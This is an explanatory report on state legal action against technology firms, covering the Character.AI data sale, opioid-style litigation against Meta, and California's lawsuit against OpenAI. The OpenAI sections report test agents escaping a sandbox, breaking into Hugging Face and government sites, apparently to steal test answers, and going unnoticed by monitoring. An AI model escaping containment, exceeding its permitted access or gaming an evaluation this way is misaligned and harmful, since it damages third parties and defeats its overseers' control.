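On 23 November, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general, including Bonta, filed an objection to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The platform held the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The number of minors could be higher, since some children probably gave a false age. Some had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The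 data also included IP addresses and risk scores for users the company had flagged.

The attorneys general made several arguments:

- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and it could sell the data again.
- The company had promised users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".
- Federal law requires a parent's verified permission before a company shares personal information about children under 13.
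- Nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that state consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require.

They asked the court to reject the terms and, at a minimum, to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. Bonta went further than he had in February, saying of the planned sale, "This kind of behavior is illegal under federal and California law" (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). He had a firmer basis for calling the sale illegal, because a written promise not to sell data is much easier to enforce than a general duty to keep a chatbot safe. Bankruptcy law also restricts sales of personal data that would break the seller's own privacy policy.

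Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), almost two and a half times the opening offer. Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent license to some of Character.ai's technology and for certain legal claims. Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder for the platform.

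Character.AI says the buyer will keep the platform running and is not a "data buyer". It also says that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. If the final contract confirms this, the attorneys general will have won one of their main demands.

However, it may not cover everyone they wanted to protect. They had asked for special treatment of chats that users "created when they were minors", and anyone who was 17 when the company ended open-ended chats for minors will be 18 by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the company will count those users as adults and transfer their old conversations. Children who registered as adults may not be covered either. Adults' chats, including what they told the "therapist" characters, will transfer with the platform, and the announcement sets no specific limits on how the buyer may use them.

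Adam's Law will ban operators from selling children's personal information collected through a companion chatbot, but only from July 2027. Character.AI expects to complete the sale before then, around 31 December 2026. The bankruptcy court still has to approve it at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

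## Connecticut's comparison of AI harms with the opioid crisis

William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, gave the February interview together with Bonta. He called the harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time" and said, "This affects all of our children." In Reuters' paraphrase, he also said it was shaping up to be a bigger battle than the one over opioids. Overdoses of opioids, which include painkillers such as OxyContin and related illegal drugs, have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans.

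He may have meant that the legal fight will be bigger, with more lawsuits and more money. That is plausible, and it fits the paraphrase better than the other reading, that AI and social media do more harm than opioids. If he did mean the latter, the evidence is strongly against him, at least on deaths.

Tong had earlier compared social media to the opioid crisis. When Connecticut and other states sued Meta in 2023, he recalled his years of work on opioid addiction and said the state now faced an addiction crisis "that targets children, young people", CT Mirror reported. In December 2025 he became president of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). *As Tong takes leadership of attorneys general, states confront tech on AI* (Swift, 2025) reported that he saw the social media lawsuits as the successor to the states' fights over tobacco and opioids, because all three involve addiction.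 He called the lawsuits "the defining fight of our time". Two months later, he used nearly the same phrase for AI and social media together. His official initiative as president, however, was on the cost of living, according to NAAG.

Tong doesn't seem to have published a fuller version of the comparison in February. The day after the interview, he submitted testimony to Connecticut's legislature that called social media platforms "addictive by design", but the passage in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Submits Testimony Supporting Legislation Combatting Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) doesn't mention opioids or AI.

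### What Connecticut has done about AI

On 25 February Tong released a memorandum on how existing state law applies to AI. It covers civil rights, privacy, data security, antitrust and the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's counterpart to California's Unfair Competition Law. Tong gives the Grok images as his example of serious harm in *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut Attorney General, 2026). He had helped lead the January letter from 35 attorneys general to xAI.

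Existing law had gaps, however. Tong's office received close to 70 complaints under the state's data privacy act in the year before February 2026, and about a third involved companies or data that the act exempts, according to CT Mirror (2026).

The legislature passed new rules on AI and social media that spring. The State Senate approved Senate Bill 5 on 21 April, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026). Tong welcomed its final passage on 1 May. The legislation requires chatbot operators to have protocols for detecting self-harm and to tell users that they are talking to an AI companion.

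According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Statement on Final Passage of Legislation* (2026), the legislation also requires operators to keep minors out if a chatbot is "capable of encouraging self-harm and offering mental health services". This resembles the "foreseeably capable" test in the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, and if courts read it literally, it could likewise exclude teenagers from many products. It is not entirely clear from the summary whether a chatbot must meet both conditions or only one.

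Connecticut has gained the most in court from its social media case against Meta, which ended in a settlement in August. Tong and other attorneys general challenged the sale of Character.AI users' chats. In the fall, he also asked the state's utility regulator to review how utilities use AI.

### How the opioid lawsuits worked

Tong's interest in opioids is partly local because Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, had its headquarters in Stamford, Connecticut. Tong and Bonta were among nine attorneys general who fought an earlier bankruptcy plan for Purdue because the plan offered too little money and protected the company's owners, the Sackler family.

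More than 3,000 states, cities, counties and tribes sued over opioids. They alleged that manufacturers had played down the risk of addiction, that distributors had shipped suspiciously large orders and that pharmacies had filled prescriptions they should have questioned. Most states sued in their own courts. Local governments filed most of the federal lawsuits, which Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland handled together from December 2017.

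The governments relied mainly on consumer protection law, which let them seek penalties for deceptive marketing, and public nuisance law, which let them ask the companies to pay for addiction treatment and other ways of reducing the harm.

Shared evidence made the cases much stronger. Polster ordered the Drug Enforcement Administration to give the plaintiffs its database of opioid shipments, which showed where companies had sent 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. A small county could never have collected this data by itself. A few test trials then gave both sides an idea of what the remaining cases were worth, and most of the large companies settled nationally.

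| Defendants | Maximum national settlement |
|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (distributors) | $21 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion |
| CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | $13.8 billion |
| Teva and Allergan | $6.6 billion |
| Purdue and the Sacklers | $7.4 billion |

These settlements total about $54 billion, which the companies will pay over as many as 18 years. Most of the money must go toward treatment, prevention and similar measures. The Purdue settlement took effect around 1 May 2026, when the company was due to dissolve, according to the Connecticut Attorney General.

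On his campaign website, William Tong gives lower figures of $32.5 billion nationwide and about $400 million for Connecticut. The national figure is probably several years old, because it matches the sum of $26 billion from the distributors and Johnson & Johnson, an earlier $6 billion offer from the Sacklers and $573 million from the consulting firm McKinsey. If it was calculated that way, it leaves out the pharmacies, and Connecticut's share is now probably higher too.

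### Public nuisance and abatement

The traditional examples of a public nuisance are blocked roads and polluted rivers, which interfere with rights the public shares. In California, the government generally has to show that:

1. a condition harms health, safety or the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people
2. the harm is substantial, and unreasonable when weighed against the usefulness of the conduct behind it
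3. the defendant created the condition or helped to create it
4. the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm

The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the nuisance or paying for its removal. Unlike damages, which compensate someone for past losses, abatement money pays to fix the problem that remains. A judge normally decides on abatement without a jury.

The main California precedent for applying this to a product is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which ten cities and counties sued three companies over lead paint in old houses. A state appeals court held that selling a dangerous product was not enough for liability, but that the companies were liable because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was hazardous. It treated safe housing as a shared community resource. The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion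 for inspecting homes and removing lead. The appeals court limited this to houses built before 1951, cutting the amount to $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

Other courts have rejected the theory. Rhode Island's highest court refused to apply it to lead paint in 2008. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that public nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products, and gave three reasons:

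- Products usually harm individuals, without interfering with a right the public shares.
- A manufacturer loses control of a product after selling it.
- Manufacturers could remain liable forever.

The Ohio Supreme Court's 2024 decision is narrower because it depends on the wording of a state statute. Two counties had won $650 million from CVS, Walgreens and Walmart in federal court, but the state court ruled that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished common-law nuisance claims over the sale of products. The ruling therefore has little bearing on states without a similar statute.

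California judges reached different results in opioid cases. In 2021, a state judge ruled for several manufacturers because local governments had not proved that false marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. The next year, a federal judge applying California law found Walgreens liable to San Francisco. In Connecticut, a state judge dismissed the opioid lawsuits of 37 municipalities in 2019 because their losses were too indirect. Tong could avoid that problem by suing on behalf of the state under the Unfair Trade Practices Act.

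### The social media trials of 2026

The nearest evidence on whether the opioid strategy works against technology companies comes from five results against Meta in 2026.

| Date | Case | Main legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico v. Meta, jury trial | Unfair Practices Act | $375 million |
| 25 March | Individual plaintiff v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Failure to warn | $6 million |
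| 6 August | New Mexico v. Meta, decision by a judge | Public nuisance | $567 million fund and safety measures |
| 26 August | States v. Meta, federal court in Oakland | Consumer protection and children's privacy | Settlement of $12.19 billion to $17.1 billion |
| 21 October | New Mexico v. Meta, over Facebook user data | Unfair Practices Act | $25 billion |

In the first New Mexico case, the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

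The Los Angeles case was about one 20-year-old woman who said the platforms had addicted her. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question (Good Morning America, 2026). Half of the $6 million was compensation and half was punitive damages (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Meta responded that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). A judge denied the companies a new trial on 10 June, and they still plan to appeal (Levine, *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

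New Mexico's nuisance case is the closest to the opioid lawsuits. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that the state was in a teen mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause", according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. Under that approach, Meta can be liable even if, as it argues, no single app explains the crisis. In *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan compares the ruling to those against lead paint manufacturers and polluting factories.

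The state had asked for $3.7 billion, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-New-Mexico-Seeks-3-7B-Meta-May-2026* (2026), so it got about 15% of that. Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. These measures apply only in New Mexico, have no deadline and could be overturned on appeal, as PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* explains.

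The Oakland trial of the states' case against Meta began on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement with 51 attorneys general, including Tong and Bonta. There was therefore no verdict on whether Meta had harmed children. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The widely reported $17 billion is the most Meta could pay under its settlement. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $17.1 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat agree to comparable terms. Connecticut will get up to $265.4 million, at least half of it to repair harm to young people. California will get $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion.

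Tong's office also describes a "hard cap" of two hours a day for children across Instagram and Facebook. Parents can lift the limit, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), so it is a strong default. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies.

The $25 billion order in October is larger than all the other results combined. But it concerns misleading statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and does not show that social media harms children. A jury counted 43,899,720 violations, which at $5,000 each would have cost Meta about $219 billion. According to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, the judge reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

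### Where the comparison holds for lawsuits

Tong's comparison describes well how states can sue. The Meta settlement followed the pattern of the opioid cases, with a joint investigation, coordinated lawsuits, a test trial and a national deal that pays for prevention and treatment. It is also already comparable in size. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement outside tobacco. That leaves out the $21 billion from the opioid distributors, unless their shares are counted separately, but no single opioid company agreed to pay as much as Meta.

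Purdue went bankrupt, but for Meta even the maximum payment averages $1.7 billion a year. That is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, which *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts at $201 billion.

AI lawsuits are at a much earlier stage than the opioid lawsuits. In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Bonta sued the next month over a cyberattack and added a public nuisance claim.

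In some ways, chatbots are an easier legal target than opioids. An opioid pill reached the patient through a manufacturer, a distributor, a doctor and a pharmacist, each of whom could blame the others. A chatbot company usually deals with users directly. It also keeps control of its model, because it runs the model on its own servers and can change it at any time. This weakens the Oklahoma court's second objection, except for models that people download and run themselves.

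The market is also fairly concentrated. In 2025 the attorneys general needed to write to only 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, to raise their concerns about chatbots (the Connecticut Attorney General lists them all). Concentration helped the states with opioids too, because the three largest opioid distributors handled most of the country's prescription drugs.

Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes over OxyContin in 2007 and again in 2020, which made it hard to argue that the company had acted in good faith. Tong's office says the states' investigation found that Meta had internally documented harm to young users' mental health. There is less public evidence of what AI companies knew about harms from their products. Meta's rules allowing "romantic" chats with children are an exception, and investigators would need subpoenas to learn how common such documents are.

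The comparison is weakest for litigation on the question of speech. The opioid companies could claim free speech protection for some of their marketing but not for the pills, whereas a chatbot's product is text, which may be protected speech. Social media companies can also invoke Section 230. New Mexico avoided that defense by challenging Meta's conduct in "designing and maintaining its products" instead of suing it as a publisher, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The same approach could work against a chatbot that keeps children talking for hours, but it is less likely to work if the state's real objection is to what the chatbot said.

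The Oklahoma court's first objection, about public rights, could also be a serious problem for AI cases. A fake nude or a harmful conversation injures a particular person, and many such injuries don't automatically add up to a public nuisance. Biedscheid's ruling suggests a court may accept a statewide health crisis as the public harm, but a state would need evidence that AI had contributed to one.

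### Where it fails as a measure of harm

About 806,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. About 79,000 of them died in 2023. There are no official statistics on deaths linked to chatbots or social media, but suicide figures give a rough upper limit for the young people Tong was most concerned about. Around 7,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 die by suicide each year. Even if AI and social media caused all these deaths, the total would be less than a tenth of the opioid deaths in 2023.

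Tong could object that most recent opioid deaths involve illegally made fentanyl, which the companies he sued did not sell. Prescription opioids were involved in about 13,000 deaths in 2023. Counting only those deaths narrows the gap, but leaves out people who became addicted to prescribed pills and later died from illegal drugs.

The causal evidence is also much stronger for opioids. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans, Lieber and Powell, 2022) compares the rest of the country with five states, including California, that required special prescription forms when OxyContin came out in 1996. Purdue expected fewer sales in those five states, so it marketed the drug less there. Overdose deaths afterward grew much more slowly there than elsewhere, which suggests that the marketing of OxyContin caused many of the deaths in other states.

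The evidence on social media is less convincing. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Evidence on chatbots is newer and consists largely of individual cases. A saved conversation can show exactly what a chatbot told someone before a death, more detail than most opioid cases offered, but it can't show how many people chatbots harm or help overall.

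The two kinds of addiction differ as well. Opioids cause physical dependence, withdrawal and fatal overdoses, and opioid addiction is an established medical diagnosis. The standard US psychiatric manual has no diagnosis of social media or chatbot addiction. Some people clearly struggle to stop using these products, but companies in many industries try to bring customers back. In *State’s concern about social-media harm to kids is laughably hypocritical*, Connecticut columnist Powell (2026) argues that everyone in news and entertainment tries to addict an audience, "more or less". Powell's argument leaves out the states' claims that Meta hid the risks and collected children's data illegally, but it's a fair warning against using "addiction" as if it meant the same for a drug and an app.

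Opioids remain essential for severe pain after surgery or in advanced cancer, so the lawsuits aimed to change how companies sold them rather than to ban them. AI has many more uses, most of them unrelated to companionship or sexual images. A fair comparison of total harm would have to subtract the benefits of both products, and nobody has done this convincingly for AI.

Tong's best argument is the number of people exposed. Most people never misuse opioids, while State Senator James Maroney, who works with Tong on the issue, cited research that 75% of teenagers have interacted with a companion chatbot. If even a small share of them suffer lasting harm, the total could be large, but the available research isn't enough to estimate that share.

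## OpenAI, from the 2025 restructuring to the November 2026 lawsuit

When Bonta gave his February interview, his office already had a formal relationship with OpenAI, but not with xAI, because California's attorney general supervises charities and OpenAI began as one. Nine months later, Bonta sued OpenAI under different laws, over an attack on another company's computers by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

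### Why California had a say in the restructuring

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit as a rich charity with shares in the business.

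A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. It has no shareholders to object if its directors give up those assets for too little, and members of the public generally can't sue. In California, the attorney general enforces this duty and can demand a charity's records and take its directors to court. The OpenAI nonprofit's main asset was its control of a company that was becoming one of the most valuable in the world. Bonta therefore had to consider whether the nonprofit would get a fair price for that control, and whether any price could make up for losing its say over how OpenAI builds AI.

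Delaware had a similar interest. In a separate complaint against the company, the Florida Attorney General describes the OpenAI Foundation as a Delaware corporation with its principal place of business in San Francisco.

After talks with the offices of Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The revised plan took effect on 28 October 2025. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, subject to conditions.

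### The October 2025 terms

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

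The Foundation holds only a 26% stake in the Group, but controls it through a special right to appoint and remove its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's first chair under the new structure, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the Group's board but can observe its meetings.

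The attorneys general kept access to the company, including advance notice of significant changes to its governance. OpenAI also promised to stay in California, which makes it easier for Bonta's office to oversee.

The Foundation's board is not much of a check on the Group, however wide its powers, because the two boards have mostly the same directors. The Delaware conditions required only two Foundation directors, one of them Kolter, to stay off the Group's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it.

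These terms explain the "ongoing interest" in OpenAI's safety that Bonta mentioned to Reuters. His office could ask about safety without first suspecting a violation, because safety was part of the agreement that let the restructuring go ahead. But the terms gave him no vote on the committee and no say over individual experiments.

The committee's remit covers development as well as release, including the kind of testing that went wrong in July 2026. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI was reviewing the attack with outside advisers under the committee's oversight. It is not public whether the committee had looked closely at the test environment before the attack.

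### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation to test how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The models were working as agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, but some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says they were trying to steal the answers to the test, and calls the break-in the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack on their own.

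About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Bonta's complaint, adds that the agents took about 17,600 separate actions against the platform. Xinhua reported that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

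OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. By its own account, it learned what had happened from Hugging Face, days after the attack.

OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security failure, but later attributed it to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their task in ways the company did not intend. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the attack the most severe activity of this kind it has found and says an "internal-only research model" was mainly responsible.

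More incidents came to light over the next two months. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six, along with a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Agents had also got into government websites in Australia and the United States. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations by 30 September. The list in Bonta's complaint includes foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own critical systems.

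Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency". He also wanted $100 million worth of computing resources to help build defenses against such attacks, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### The investigation and the subpoena

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September. He served the subpoena on Wednesday 30 September and made it public the next day. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says he served it "yesterday", but the web page's timestamp is from late on 30 September, which wrongly suggests that he served it on 29 September. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* confirms that the announcement came on Thursday 1 October.

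Bonta said in his statement that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release. He had not yet accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on Monday 16 November 2026. The foundation is the charity he supervises, and it controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, so he did not bring a separate claim under charity law or, from what is public, accuse OpenAI of breaking the 2025 terms.

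### The claim that OpenAI misled the public

Under the UCL, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI had described robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to keep the models from doing damage outside them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI in fact "ignored or missed signs" for weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

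The phrases "strict control" and "constant oversight" are the state's summary. A court will want OpenAI's exact statements, and it will matter a lot whether the company was describing its existing practices or its plans. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's public document on managing severe risks. That would be a fairly specific promise, which a court could check against company records.

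Breaking an internal policy does not by itself deceive anyone, though. The state has to connect the broken policy to something the public heard.

OpenAI could argue that ordinary customers pay no attention to how it runs its experiments. Someone who uses ChatGPT for homework, for example, probably hasn't read the Preparedness Framework. But a business that lets OpenAI's agents into its computer systems has much more reason to care whether the company can control those agents, so the state's case looks stronger for business customers.

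A 2002 California Supreme Court decision about Nike may help Bonta. The court let a UCL case go ahead over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. It treated those statements as commercial speech, which the state can regulate if it is misleading, even though they were about how the company made its products. Statements about how OpenAI tests its models are similar. The Nike case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the company had misled anyone.

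The UCL also prohibits "unfair" practices, and Bonta could use that ban to challenge the testing itself, regardless of what OpenAI had said about it. The ban on "unlawful" practices, which relies on violations of other laws, is harder to use. The most obvious law to cite would be California's computer crime statute, which generally applies only when someone accesses a system knowingly and without permission. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, made a similar point about hacking law in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying "It's not enough that you hack a website". OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face, and no court has settled whose knowledge counts when an AI agent acts by itself.

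### The public nuisance claim

Bonta's second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. He argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments.

In one respect this is a more traditional nuisance case than those over opioids and lead paint, because the attack looks more like a factory letting chemicals escape into a river. OpenAI ran the tests on its own systems and could stop them at any time, so the Oklahoma court's objection about products that have left a manufacturer's control doesn't apply.

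By comparison, Florida's lawsuit treats ChatGPT, a consumer product, as a public nuisance, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. That theory is closer to the one used in the opioid cases and has the same weaknesses.

But the state still has to show substantial harm to the public. The proven damage at Hugging Face was limited, and even the longer list of incidents involves only the organizations whose systems the agents entered. Most internet users have not been harmed so far, so Bonta's argument depends heavily on future risk.

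California courts can act against a nuisance before it causes its full harm, but a judge will want evidence that the danger is real and continuing. The number of incidents is some evidence of that, and so is OpenAI's decision to resume training. According to Headwaters Wire, the company announced a pause for its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. OpenAI will presumably reply that its new safeguards have removed any nuisance there was.

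### How many times OpenAI lost control

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Six days after the filing, Bonta gave a similar number but a different description, calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents" in the California Department of Justice's *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026).

The quoted part of the complaint does not establish that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face, though anyone who reads only the newsletter could conclude that they did. An agent can escape control without attacking anyone, for example by using a website it was supposed to leave alone or by continuing to work after it should have stopped.

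Other figures in circulation count different things again.

| Number | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, as admitted to the state | Bonta, in the complaint |
| At least 80 | "Cyber incidents" | Bonta, in his newsletter |
| 27 | Incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly | Xinhua, from the complaint |
| 100 | Outside organizations that OpenAI notified by 30 September | OpenAI, via Duball |

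The 100 notices may cover fewer than 100 incidents, because one incident can affect several organizations. OpenAI also sent notices when a model had affected a website or service without breaching any security.

The state's most useful comparison is between 27 and 80. If both figures use the same definition, the public had heard of about a third of the cases. OpenAI could say that the others were minor or stayed inside its own systems, but it would then have to describe them, which Bonta says it has refused to do.

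### OpenAI's reply and the missing information

OpenAI has not yet answered the lawsuit in court. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) gives his statement at length.

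The first point has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Duball reported that the Federal Trade Commission was also looking at several developers.

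It is a weak legal defense to say that other companies have the same problem. An attorney general can choose which company to sue first, and a shared problem doesn't excuse a misleading statement about it. Industry practice matters more to the nuisance claim, where a court has to decide whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably, though the court could find that the whole industry was careless.

OpenAI's claim to openness and Bonta's complaint of obstruction may both be partly right. The company published a long report on the Hugging Face attack, but that didn't meet the demand from Bonta's office for records of 80 incidents. The office wanted detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company", and it says the subpoenas produced little that wasn't already public.

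Forty-seven days is not long to comply with a subpoena of this size. Companies often negotiate which records to hand over first, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. He sued instead, which lets him demand documents and question employees as part of the case and may get him the same records.

The independence of the outside reviews could also become an issue. OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, in their reviews of the attack, Duball reported. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The firings give the state a reason to ask what the evaluators received and what the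 company kept from them, though they don't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

### A case without a consumer product

Most state lawsuits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT. The eight states that sued in October, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, coordinated their cases, share outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Like the Raine family's case, those suits are about customers' conversations with a product on the market.

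Bonta's case is about unreleased models from which OpenAI had deliberately removed or omitted safeguards that its released models have. The UCL is a consumer protection law, but it applies to any "business act or practice", and developing and testing models is a large part of OpenAI's business.

Monetary remedies would be harder to obtain because the model was unreleased. For restitution, the state would need to link ChatGPT subscriptions to OpenAI's assurances about its laboratory, and few customers are likely to say they subscribed because of the sandboxes. Making OpenAI surrender profits would also be difficult, because an unreleased model earns nothing directly. Bonta could argue that careless testing let OpenAI release later models sooner and that it should give up the extra profit, but that amount would be very hard to calculate.

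The lack of a product helps him, by contrast, on the nuisance claim. Neither Hugging Face nor the government agencies whose websites the agents entered ever agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, so nobody can say that they accepted the risk by signing up.

### Whether the attack was foreseeable

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI calls it unprecedented. Both can be right, since the people in charge may have reason to expect a kind of accident that has never happened before.

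According to the state, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It was testing its models' ability to carry out such attacks, and it knew the models could behave unpredictably. OpenAI only had to know that a model built to find weaknesses might find one in its own container; it didn't have to predict that the agents would target Hugging Face.

OpenAI's best answer is that warning about a general danger is different from knowing about a particular flaw. Developers warn about many dangers that never happen. A court shouldn't treat every published warning as proof of negligence, because that would punish the companies that discuss risks most openly.

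The company also has a good reason for removing the safeguards. Testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, so they have to switch off the refusals to learn how dangerous it is. Doing so makes the sandbox and the monitoring more important, because little else keeps the model off the internet.

The most important evidence will probably be the warning signs in the weeks before the attack, but "ignored or missed" could mean two very different things. If employees continued the tests after seeing that agents had escaped, the attack was plainly foreseeable and OpenAI's public assurances look much worse. If the signs were in computer logs that nobody had read, the state has a case about poor monitoring, which is serious but easier for OpenAI to defend against. The complaint's opening pages do not make clear which happened.

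Foreseeability matters less to the deception claim, which doesn't depend on whether OpenAI expected an attack.

### What a court could order

Bonta is asking the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He is also seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, or $5,000 per violation combined. As in the Grok cases, the total depends on what the court counts as a violation.

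| One violation per | Number | Maximum from both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over agents | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Misled Californian user (invented figure) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The first three rows fit a claim that the testing itself was unfair or unlawful. The last row fits the deception claim and is the only one that would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. The state would have to show how many Californians OpenAI's statements reached and why each person counts as a separate violation.

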